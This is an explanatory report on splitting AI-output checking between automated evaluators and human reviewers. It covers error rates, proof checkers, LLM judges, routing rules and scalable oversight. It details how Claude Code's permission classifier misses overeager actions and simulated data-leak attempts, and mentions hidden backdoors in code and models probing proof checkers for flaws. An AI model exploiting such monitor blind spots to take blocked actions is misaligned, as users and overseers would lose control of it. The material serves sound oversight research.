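# Dividing verification work between automated evaluators and time-limited human reviewers

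## Why checking is divided between machines and people

Organisations that use AI systems to write code, answer customers or assess applications need to tell good output from bad. Automated evaluators do much of this checking. They are programs that pass, fail or score an item without a person, such as software tests, proof checkers, classifiers and LLM judges (large language models that grade the output of an AI system). Human reviewers do the rest. They examine items and can confirm or overturn the automated verdict.

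Checking is divided mostly because AI systems can produce far more than people can review. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each item can check 96 items in an eight-hour day without breaks. An AI system may produce 10,000 items in the same day, and reading them all would take about 104 such reviewers.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an InfoQ report that coding agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, each a proposed code change that needs someone's approval. Reviewing 1,300 of them at five minutes each would take about 108 hours, a week's work for three people, which a large company can staff. But five minutes is a short time to review a change to a payments system, and at an hour each, the same reviews would take more than thirty people. The shortage of reviewers therefore depends on the minutes per item as much as on the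 number of items.

### Verdicts and errors

Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 items are bad, so the base rate (the share of items that are bad) is 1%. Suppose also that an automated evaluator flags 90 of the bad items and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad item | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Good item | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
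| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A miss is a bad item that a checker passes, and a false alarm is a good item that it flags. This evaluator gives the right verdict on 95% of items, but a program that passed every item unread would be right on 99%, because 99% of the items are good. With so many good items, even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. Only 90 of the evaluator's 585 flags, about 15%, point to a real fault.

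The evaluator still helps a great deal. If the reviewer picks 96 items at random from the full 10,000, about one will be bad, compared with about fifteen if she picks them from the flagged pile. But she cannot find any of the ten bad items the evaluator missed, because they are not in the flagged pile.

Many evaluators also report a confidence, which is their estimate of the probability that a verdict is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated evaluator is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence. Good calibration on average can hide large differences in accuracy between passes and flags. If the evaluator in the table reported 95% confidence in every verdict, it would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though its passes would be right 99.9% of the time and its flags only 15%. Its confidence would not help anyone decide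 which verdicts need a second look.

The problem may persist even as AI systems make fewer mistakes, because the volume of work to check also grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon argued in his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes the full sentence at the start of its first section. The less famous second half, that someone then has to allocate the attention among the sources competing for it, matters more for checking. A Conversable Economist blog post,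 *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), reprints the main passages of Simon's essay.

Simon also observed that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them with their reading time included. By the same reasoning, if an AI system generates a report for a few pence and a person takes an hour to check it, the main expense is the reviewer's time.

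From this he drew a test for any new information-processing unit, whether a computer or a department. Such a unit lightens the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information that others previously received than it produces; it must be a thing that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". The evaluator in the table turns 50,000 minutes of possible reading into 2,925 minutes of flags, but whether it passes the test depends on how much people read before. If they read all 10,000 items, the evaluator has relieved them of most of the work. If one reviewer read 96 and ignored the rest, she now has six times as much to read as fits in her working day. The flagged items are far more likely to be bad than the ones she read before, but she still needs a way to choose among them.

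### Work that costs too much to check

Scalable oversight covers methods for letting people supervise AI work that is too abundant or too difficult to check unaided. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the central case is one where AI systems take many actions, and people could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but don't have time to do that for each. The aim is then to get better oversight per hour of human time. People who worry about supervising advanced AI often picture an action so subtle that no human could judge it, and Shlegeris thinks this has drawn attention away from the more common case.

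He grants that the distinction between unaffordable and incomprehensible disappears in extreme cases, where judging an action would take more than an AI project's entire budget. But no project spends its entire budget on one action. It must set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault the reviewers can find. If one reviewer's day is spread evenly over 10,000 items, each gets just under three seconds. That is far too little time to find a hidden backdoor in a program, even one that an expert could understand and find in four hours. The same reviewer could make two such searches a day, but she would need to know where to look.

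An exchange in the comments under the post helps clarify what "understand" means here. An AI system is told to fix a bug and submits a pull request. The reviewer must rate how good the change is and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a vulnerability. She may need to read the surrounding code, the tests and the record of everything the system did. This is usually less work than working out the best possible fix, but it can still take a long time.

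Shlegeris argues for this but reports no measurements. His argument rests partly on his judgement that the first AI systems able to do serious damage will not be much cleverer than people, so reviewers with the whole project's budget behind them would catch a dangerous action. Someone who expects a sudden jump to far more capable systems will give less weight to the case where reviewers could catch the problem if they had enough resources. But that case seems clearly to describe the output that organisations check today. More money and time can therefore improve oversight, and it is worth asking where they would improve it most.

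Shlegeris distinguishes two ways a review process of fixed quality can fall short. Its throughput can be too low, so the budget doesn't cover enough reviews, or its latency can be too high, so the reviews arrive too late. The two problems need different remedies. If each item takes an hour to read, a second reviewer doubles the number of verdicts in a day, but an agent that has paused for permission to act still waits at least an hour for its verdict. He says lateness matters because agents lose much of their efficiency when they sit idle, and because training that uses verdicts as they arrive works worse when they arrive late.

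### A model of cheap work and costly checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use an economic model to examine how the cost of checking will change. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of work with little direction.) Like Shlegeris, they point out that a person who can judge one agent's output runs out of hours when a hundred agents work at once.

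The model lines up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, with *i* running from 0 to 1, and gives each task two costs:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \, t(i)}{S}$$

The cost to automate, $c_A$, falls as *K* grows, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to the machine. The cost to verify, $c_H$, depends on the wage *w*, the stock of human experience *S*, and the feedback latency *t*, which is how long the truth about an outcome takes to emerge. This latency is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because somebody carries the liability in the meantime, so $c_H$ includes more than the time spent reading.

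Firms hand a task to machines when $c_A$ is below the wage. Checking it is affordable when $c_H$ is below a verification budget *B*, the most anyone will pay to have the task verified. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that pass the automation test minus the share that pass the verification test. Doubling the amount of computing, *K*, doubles the number of tasks worth automating, until machines can do them all. Because $c_H$ does not depend on *K*, the gap widens as computing grows.

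The gap is a rough gauge, as the paper acknowledges. If 40% of tasks are worth automating and 40% are affordable to verify, the gap is zero. But the two groups may overlap by only half, which leaves a fifth of all tasks cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The paper calls these tasks the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms deploy AI there anyway because a failure costs them less than checking would, and others bear the rest of the damage. The authors expect expert review to be rationed and done by sampling, with experts assigned to sectors such as healthcare and finance, where failure is expensive for the firm itself.

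Catalini and colleagues argue that automating the work of beginners removes the training that would have made them reviewers, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, experience grows through routine work and deliberate practice and decays at a rate *d*, so it settles at the share of time spent on both, divided by *d*. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and automation then cuts routine work to a fifth of their time. The total falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so experience eventually halves, and at a fixed wage every task costs twice as much to verify. More practice, for instance in simulations, could make up the loss.

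The Missing Junior Loop is less well supported than the model's algebra makes it appear. The equation for experience assumes that juniors learn nothing from checking AI output, which is a strong assumption about people whose job is to find mistakes. In an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience, so more experience makes verification more expensive, the opposite of what the loop requires. The two can be compatible if the extension compares experts at one moment while the loop describes a general loss of experience that makes the remaining experts scarce, but the model uses one symbol for both. The paper also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That shows fewer beginners in work, but it doesn't establish whether there will be fewer competent reviewers in ten years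 or whether today's reviewers are losing their skill.

The propositions follow from theoretical equations that were not estimated from data. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the cost of verification stays tied to human time. If machines did the verifying, that cost would also fall as computing grows. Catalini and colleagues respond that a machine checker will share the blind spots of the machine it checks, which they represent with a large penalty whose size they assume. They also count any check that a machine can fully perform, such as a unit test, as execution, so "verification" in the production model means only the work left for people. This makes the bottleneck human by definition, but how much work is left remains an open question.

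*Flow-by-Flow* gives a different reason for having a human reviewer, based on responsibility. If a person is accountable for the result, then someone must verify whatever a machine verified, and the chain of delegation ends with a person. This reason would hold even if the machines never erred.

Some early evidence comes from software firms. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools had led them to save 180% more code changes but make only 30% more software releases. They estimate that human effort and AI are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), so more of one does little without more of the other. Human work is limiting releases, but not all of the shortfall comes from checking, because people also have to decide what to launch.

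*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 655 firms that adopted coding agents. Pull requests rose by 35.7% after adoption. The firms moved people to checking, as labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Bug reports did not change significantly. These findings do not suggest a slide into unchecked deployment. However, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which fits the model, in which reviewing capacity depends on experience and is hard to expand quickly. Woodruff reasonably cautions that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports do not measure outages.

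Other firms do let machines check machines. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The sponsor sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in the second figure.

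### The path of an item

In a typical arrangement, the automated evaluator checks each item first. A routing rule then decides whether the evaluator's verdict stands or a person should review the item. Besides flagged items, the rule can send people passes that the evaluator gave with low confidence. Items bound for a person wait in a queue. With the numbers in the table, 585 flagged items join the queue each day and 96 leave, so the backlog grows by 489 a day without a stricter rule or more reviewers. At human review, a person confirms or overturns the verdict. Finally, in an audit, people examine items regardless of the evaluator's verdict, including some that it passed. The audit is the only stage where people could find the ten misses, and their chance of doing so is slim. A reviewer who spent each full workday checking 96 random items from the 9,415 passes would find a miss about once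 every ten days.

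## What automated evaluators can settle and what they leave over

The evaluator in the example had two fixed error rates, as if every fault were equally easy to catch. Real evaluators catch nearly all faults of some kinds and none of others. A proof checker hardly ever accepts an invalid step, but it cannot tell whether the theorem is the intended one. Software tests catch wrong behaviour only in the situations their authors thought to include. An LLM judge will return a verdict on anything, even a research plan that no test could grade, but it is hard to know how often to trust its verdicts.

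### Proof checkers

A proof checker takes a mathematical argument written in a formal language and checks whether each step follows by the rules of logic. Lean is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. It treats a theorem as proved only if the kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means, and the kernel checks only validity.

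On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to get through it. Yet Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that had to hold. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users maintain.)

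| Condition | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory, who vetted the definition in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Computers belonging to dozens of people, who all got the same result |
| The theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib | Two independent comparison programs |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

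People therefore had very little to read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement, which takes up two lines of Lean. In ordinary notation it is:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for}\ n=0,1,2,\dots,\quad s\neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and *s* is a complex number with real part Re(*s*). The condition on *n* excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have long understood, and *s* ≠ 1 excludes the point where the function goes to infinity. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ.

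Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has an example where forgetting this makes a statement false. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. The statement is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be 0, but Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. If the code had excluded zero but had *n* ≥ 4 by mistake, the statement would be true and provable, and only a human reader would notice that the case *n* = 3 was missing.

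The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained every definition it needed. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. An expert reading one line a minute would need about 93 hours to read them. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence because a garbled definition would often make the theorem false, but it can't rule out that the statement is true but weaker than the intended theorem.

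Sometimes a paper's code does not contain its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by Xena's count 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. One of the papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reviewer who knew only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that it proved the conjecture.

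Automated proof checking is very reliable, but only with safeguards. A proof can compile and still rest on an extra assumption, so Comparator, a Lean tool that matches statements, also checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list. Checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and its rivals. Lean's users already ran proofs through several checkers, hoping that no two would share a bug. Breitner added con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. It accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

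Even here, some runs ended without a verdict. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support one construction, and another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five files. Sutherland, who ran the checks with Claude Code, reran the first with a newer version and the second with a higher limit, and both accepted the proof. A program that treated "no answer" as "rejected" would have reported a correct proof as wrong.

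Proof checkers come close to an ideal division of labour because people have to read only the statement being proved, not the proof. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had generated in 11 days. This proof was 26 times as long, but the reading required of people did not grow in proportion. Five days after Alpöge released it, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version about 220 times shorter, with identical statements that nobody had to vet again.

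Understanding the proof is a separate and much slower job. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with AI help. The 22 November version still took thirteen numbered hypotheses as given and left their full proofs to be written up.

### Software tests

A software test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing tests show that the code behaved correctly on those inputs. They don't directly show whether it works on other inputs or whether the next programmer will be able to read it.

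METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgement. Its 2025 comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Their three projects supply some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real coding issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of those issues, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written the code.

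The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After that adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, or 35 points higher without the adjustment.

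The maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, so their decisions are a noisy standard. METR therefore also asked them how close each change was to being mergeable. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there. Results for the AI changes were much the same under this looser measure, so fussiness about finishing touches does not explain the gap.

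Some of the rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code. The existing tests missed these failures, but additional tests could catch them. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Behavioural tests cannot catch those problems, so finding them requires a style checker, an LLM judge or a person.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Merge rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. The two studies' comparisons cannot establish a trend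 either, because the 2025 tasks were much larger. Human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in that study and 17 in the 2026 study.

Failed tests were much more trustworthy than passed ones. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests. OpenAI warns in its work on coding evaluations that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works may fail.

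### LLM judges

Much of what AI systems produce cannot be checked by formal proof or by running it. An LLM judge can still grade it, and researchers usually measure the judge by how often it agrees with experts. Research proposals are hard to grade because nobody finds out whether a proposal was good until someone has done the research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, four researchers to each prompt, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and random guessing would get 50% right. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and the weakest about 41%. The estimate for human experts is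 77%.

That 77% describes unusually clear cases. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers had discussed and still held with strong confidence. The 77% figure also excludes pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. A human reviewer asked to overrule an LLM judge on an ordinary pair may add only another opinion.

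With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Guessing could have produced every other model's score, including the lowest, which was about 41%. These other models included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, and estimated the human effort at about ten minutes per proposal. The study's schedule matches that estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every fifteen proposals. With more effort, Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. But it was the only model that improved with effort in both formats tested, so longer deliberation does not reliably help models in general.

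A larger set of proposals supports the same conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled them with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Leading models approved the weak proposals 74% of the time. Harsher instructions mostly replaced false approvals with false rejections.

### When judges make the same mistakes

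If one LLM judge is weak, an obvious remedy is to add a second. How much that helps depends on whether the two have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same items. If each judge misses a share *m* of the bad items, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical. Take 100 bad items and two judges who each miss 10. With independent errors, only one item gets past both. At a correlation of 0.5, five or six do. The second judge then catches only four or five of the first one's ten misses, where independence would have led us to expect nine.

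Catalini and colleagues assume errors of this kind in their model, as shared blind spots, but do not measure how correlated they are. *SoundnessBench* allows a rough bound on the overlap. If two judges each approve 74% of weak proposals, at least 48% of the weak proposals will pass both, even if the judges' errors overlap as little as possible. If their errors were independent, about 55% would pass both.

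Baig and colleagues found a more specific bias in several models, which dwelt on how well a proposal answered its prompt despite instructions not to. This appeared to drive 42% of predictions when both proposals came from the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts. If its overall accuracy of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs.

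A majority vote would make this worse. If three judges are each right on 23% of such pairs and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right on only about 13%, because two wrong judges usually outvote a correct one. Voting helps only when the typical judge is right more than half the time.

Some biases are easier to handle. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and averaging the answers from both orders cancels much of that effect. Averaging doesn't correct a preference that stays the same in both orders. The Lean checkers were more plausibly independent because different people had written them in different programming languages, but Breitner did not rely on that independence alone.

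### Layers of checks in Claude Code

Organisations can also run evaluators in sequence, starting with checks that use little compute and adding more compute-intensive ones only where needed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes such a system and reports its error rates. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, automated evaluators make most of those permission decisions.

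Claude Code first checks an action against an allow-list. The agent may read and search files, since this cannot change anything, and may take any action covered by narrow rules the user has added. It may also edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user inspect the edits later. These rules pick out actions where a mistake would do little harm, so no one has to judge whether the agent is right.

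Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to an LLM classifier. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may reverse the decision. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If it is running without a user, it ends the session.

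| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step could not reduce the number of misses, because it reviews only actions that the filter has blocked. Based on the figures above, it released about 95% of the filter's false alarms and about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

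Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic does not say. Suppose that 10 actions in every 10,000 are dangerous. The reasoning step then removes about 810 false alarms and lets through roughly one more dangerous action than the filter alone. About one block in six would be justified after the reasoning step, compared with about one in 90 with the filter alone. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the reasoning step would remove about the same number of false alarms but let through about ten more dangerous actions instead of one.

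The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and only an audit could show how many there were.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger, such as a deletion or an overwrite of shared history, but had mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, it sometimes treated a request like "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. Changes to its instructions have not fixed this without losses that outweighed the gains. As with a formal theorem, the automated evaluator could establish what the item was but had trouble determining what a person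 had meant.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that it evaluates the agent's actions, not the agent's description of them. Including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at spotting overeager behaviour. The filter is a quick check and the reasoning step is a longer one, but they are not independent of each other, because they use the same model and the same instructions except for the last one.

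The lower false-alarm rate also means Claude Code interrupts the user less often. At 8.5%, harmless actions alone would produce twenty blocks after about 235 actions, and a long session might stop several times unnecessarily. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions. Blocks probably come in clusters, since an agent may retry something similar, so three in a row is more likely than it would be if blocks were independent. Anthropic recommends auto mode over running an agent with no checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

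Claude Code refers cases to the user only after its classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly, so the user soon learns of an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions. But if the agent takes a single dangerous action and the classifier allows it, the block count stays at zero and the user receives no prompt.

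## The rule for choosing which items a person reviews

Claude Code asks the user to step in after its classifier has blocked a set number of actions. That rule is easy to build, but it leaves out how likely the classifier is to be wrong about a particular action, how much harm a wrong verdict would do, whether the user would judge any better, and how long judging would take. A general routing rule has to include all four factors.

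### Chow's reject rule

The classic rule comes from pattern recognition, where programs sort inputs such as printed characters into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied programs that may decline to answer when a guess would be too risky. Each refusal has a cost, because someone else then has to deal with the item. If *p* is the chance that the program's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a review, then an item should go to a person when

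$$p \cdot L > c$$

If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.2, the program should handle itself every item on which it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the program's confidence therefore needs to be accurate only near this threshold. For example, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

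The estimate of what a review costs can be approximate too. In the opening example, about 15% of the flagged items and 0.1% of the passed ones were bad, so the best guess for any item, even a flagged one, is that it is good. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, Chow's rule sends people all the flagged items and none of the passed ones, provided a review costs between 0.1% and 15% of what a mistake costs. Most organisations could estimate their own costs to within a range that wide.

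Some organisations would struggle to weigh a review against an error, for instance when the review takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and the error is a missed tumour. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that they don't have to. An organisation can instead set a maximum error rate for the automated verdicts and automate as many items as that allows. Or it can fix the share of items it must automate and minimise the errors among them. Both aims lead to the same procedure as Chow's, which is to rank the items by expected loss and send those above a threshold to a person. A team that can review 500 items out of 10,000 reviews the 500 with the highest expected loss.

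Chow's rule uses the same cost for every review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost varies by item, so it can account for some items taking longer to check. But the chance that a reviewer makes a mistake also varies by item.

### Where the reviewer does better

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a program that screens for melanoma and can pass difficult cases to a doctor. The program is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which means training the program on both people's past decisions and the correct answers so that it hands over the cases where a person is likely to do better. Chow's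 rule is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every item.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if reviews are free, the most accurate policy hands over an item when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right about it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a cost *c* for calling the second checker, which in their case was a larger model:

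$$P(\text{second checker right}) - P(\text{first checker right}) > c$$

If an automated evaluator assigns its verdict a 60% probability of being correct and the reviewer would be right only 55% of the time, the evaluator should keep the item. If it assigns a probability of 90% and the reviewer would be right 99% of the time, it should hand the item over if the gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy is worth more than the time and other resources the review uses.

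Choosing items by the machine's confidence alone often works well in practice. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that if the second checker is equally accurate on every item, it adds most where the machine is least confident. They also identify three situations where this rule fails. The second checker may be a specialist, good at some kinds of item and poor at the rest. New items may differ from the ones the machine learned from, so that its confidence is no longer as good a guide to its accuracy. And some items may be so noisy that nobody can do better than chance, so sending them to people because the machine is unsure gives reviewers work they cannot do. The AI safety proposals that Baig and colleagues used to test LLM judges look like an example of this last problem, because the experts hardly agreed on them either.

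Madras and colleagues tested their method on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. They simulated the human decision-maker with a second program that had some extra information, and they reversed 30% of its predictions about younger defendants to make it unreliable on that group.

Overall, this made the simulated person less accurate than the model. The best mixture of the two still beat both, because the model learned to hand mostly older defendants to the person. A model that deferred based only on its own uncertainty did not get this benefit, however often it deferred.

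Mozannar and Sontag used photographs labelled by crowdworkers and simulated an average worker, who was right 95.2% of the time. Their system assigned 52% of the photographs to the machine, which got 99.2% of those right, and the machine and worker together reached 96.3%. A simpler method, which trained the machine without regard to the worker and then compared their estimated confidence, reached 95.1%, no better than the worker alone. Taking the worker into account during training helps because training can then focus on the photographs the machine will keep. An organisation that buys its LLM judge ready-made can't retrain it this way, but it can follow Jitkrittum and colleagues, who left both checkers unchanged and trained a small extra model to predict the gap between them.

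Deferral also changes who suffers from the errors. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier looked for hateful or offensive tweets. It wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 23 percentage points higher when they were in African-American English. The simulated reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. An organisation that cares about such gaps has to measure them in the combined system, since the gap there can be larger than either party's own.

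Later methods, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews, choose among several experts as well as between one expert and the machine.

### Spending a fixed number of minutes

A price per review is an indirect way to describe a team with a fixed number of hours. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) start from the hours and ask which items should get no human effort and how to divide the available effort among the rest.

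Raghu and colleagues used photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage from diabetes. Individual doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%, measured against a diagnosis that several doctors agreed on after discussion. The doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, yet dividing the work reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the images where the algorithm was weak, and part from using the time the algorithm saved to have more doctors review each of those images. Ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty beat both full automation and doctors working alone. Ranking them by predicted human error minus predicted machine error did better, and a ranking that used the actual errors, which nobody would know in advance, did better still. Raghu and colleagues conclude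 that predicting who will err may now be worth more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

Reviews also differ in length and in what is at stake. To include both, let *h* be the chance that the reviewer corrects the machine when it is wrong, *g* the chance that she overturns it when it is right, and *t* the minutes she needs. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, a loss of *p*(1 − *h*)*L* remains from errors she fails to correct, and she adds a loss of (1 − *p*)*gL* by overturning right verdicts. The saving per minute is therefore

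$$\frac{\big(p\,h-(1-p)\,g\big)\,L}{t}$$

The part in the large brackets equals the reviewer's accuracy on the item minus the machine's, which is the comparison that learning to defer makes. For a perfect reviewer, with *h* = 1 and *g* = 0, the formula reduces to *pL*/*t*, and comparing that with the price of a minute gives Chow's rule. To spend a budget well, rank the items by this value and work down the list until the time runs out or the value reaches zero. (A few minutes may be left over at the end that don't fit another item, but with hundreds of short reviews this hardly matters.)

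Here is an invented example with three kinds of item.

| Item | *p* | *h* | *g* | *L* | *t* | Gain per review | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
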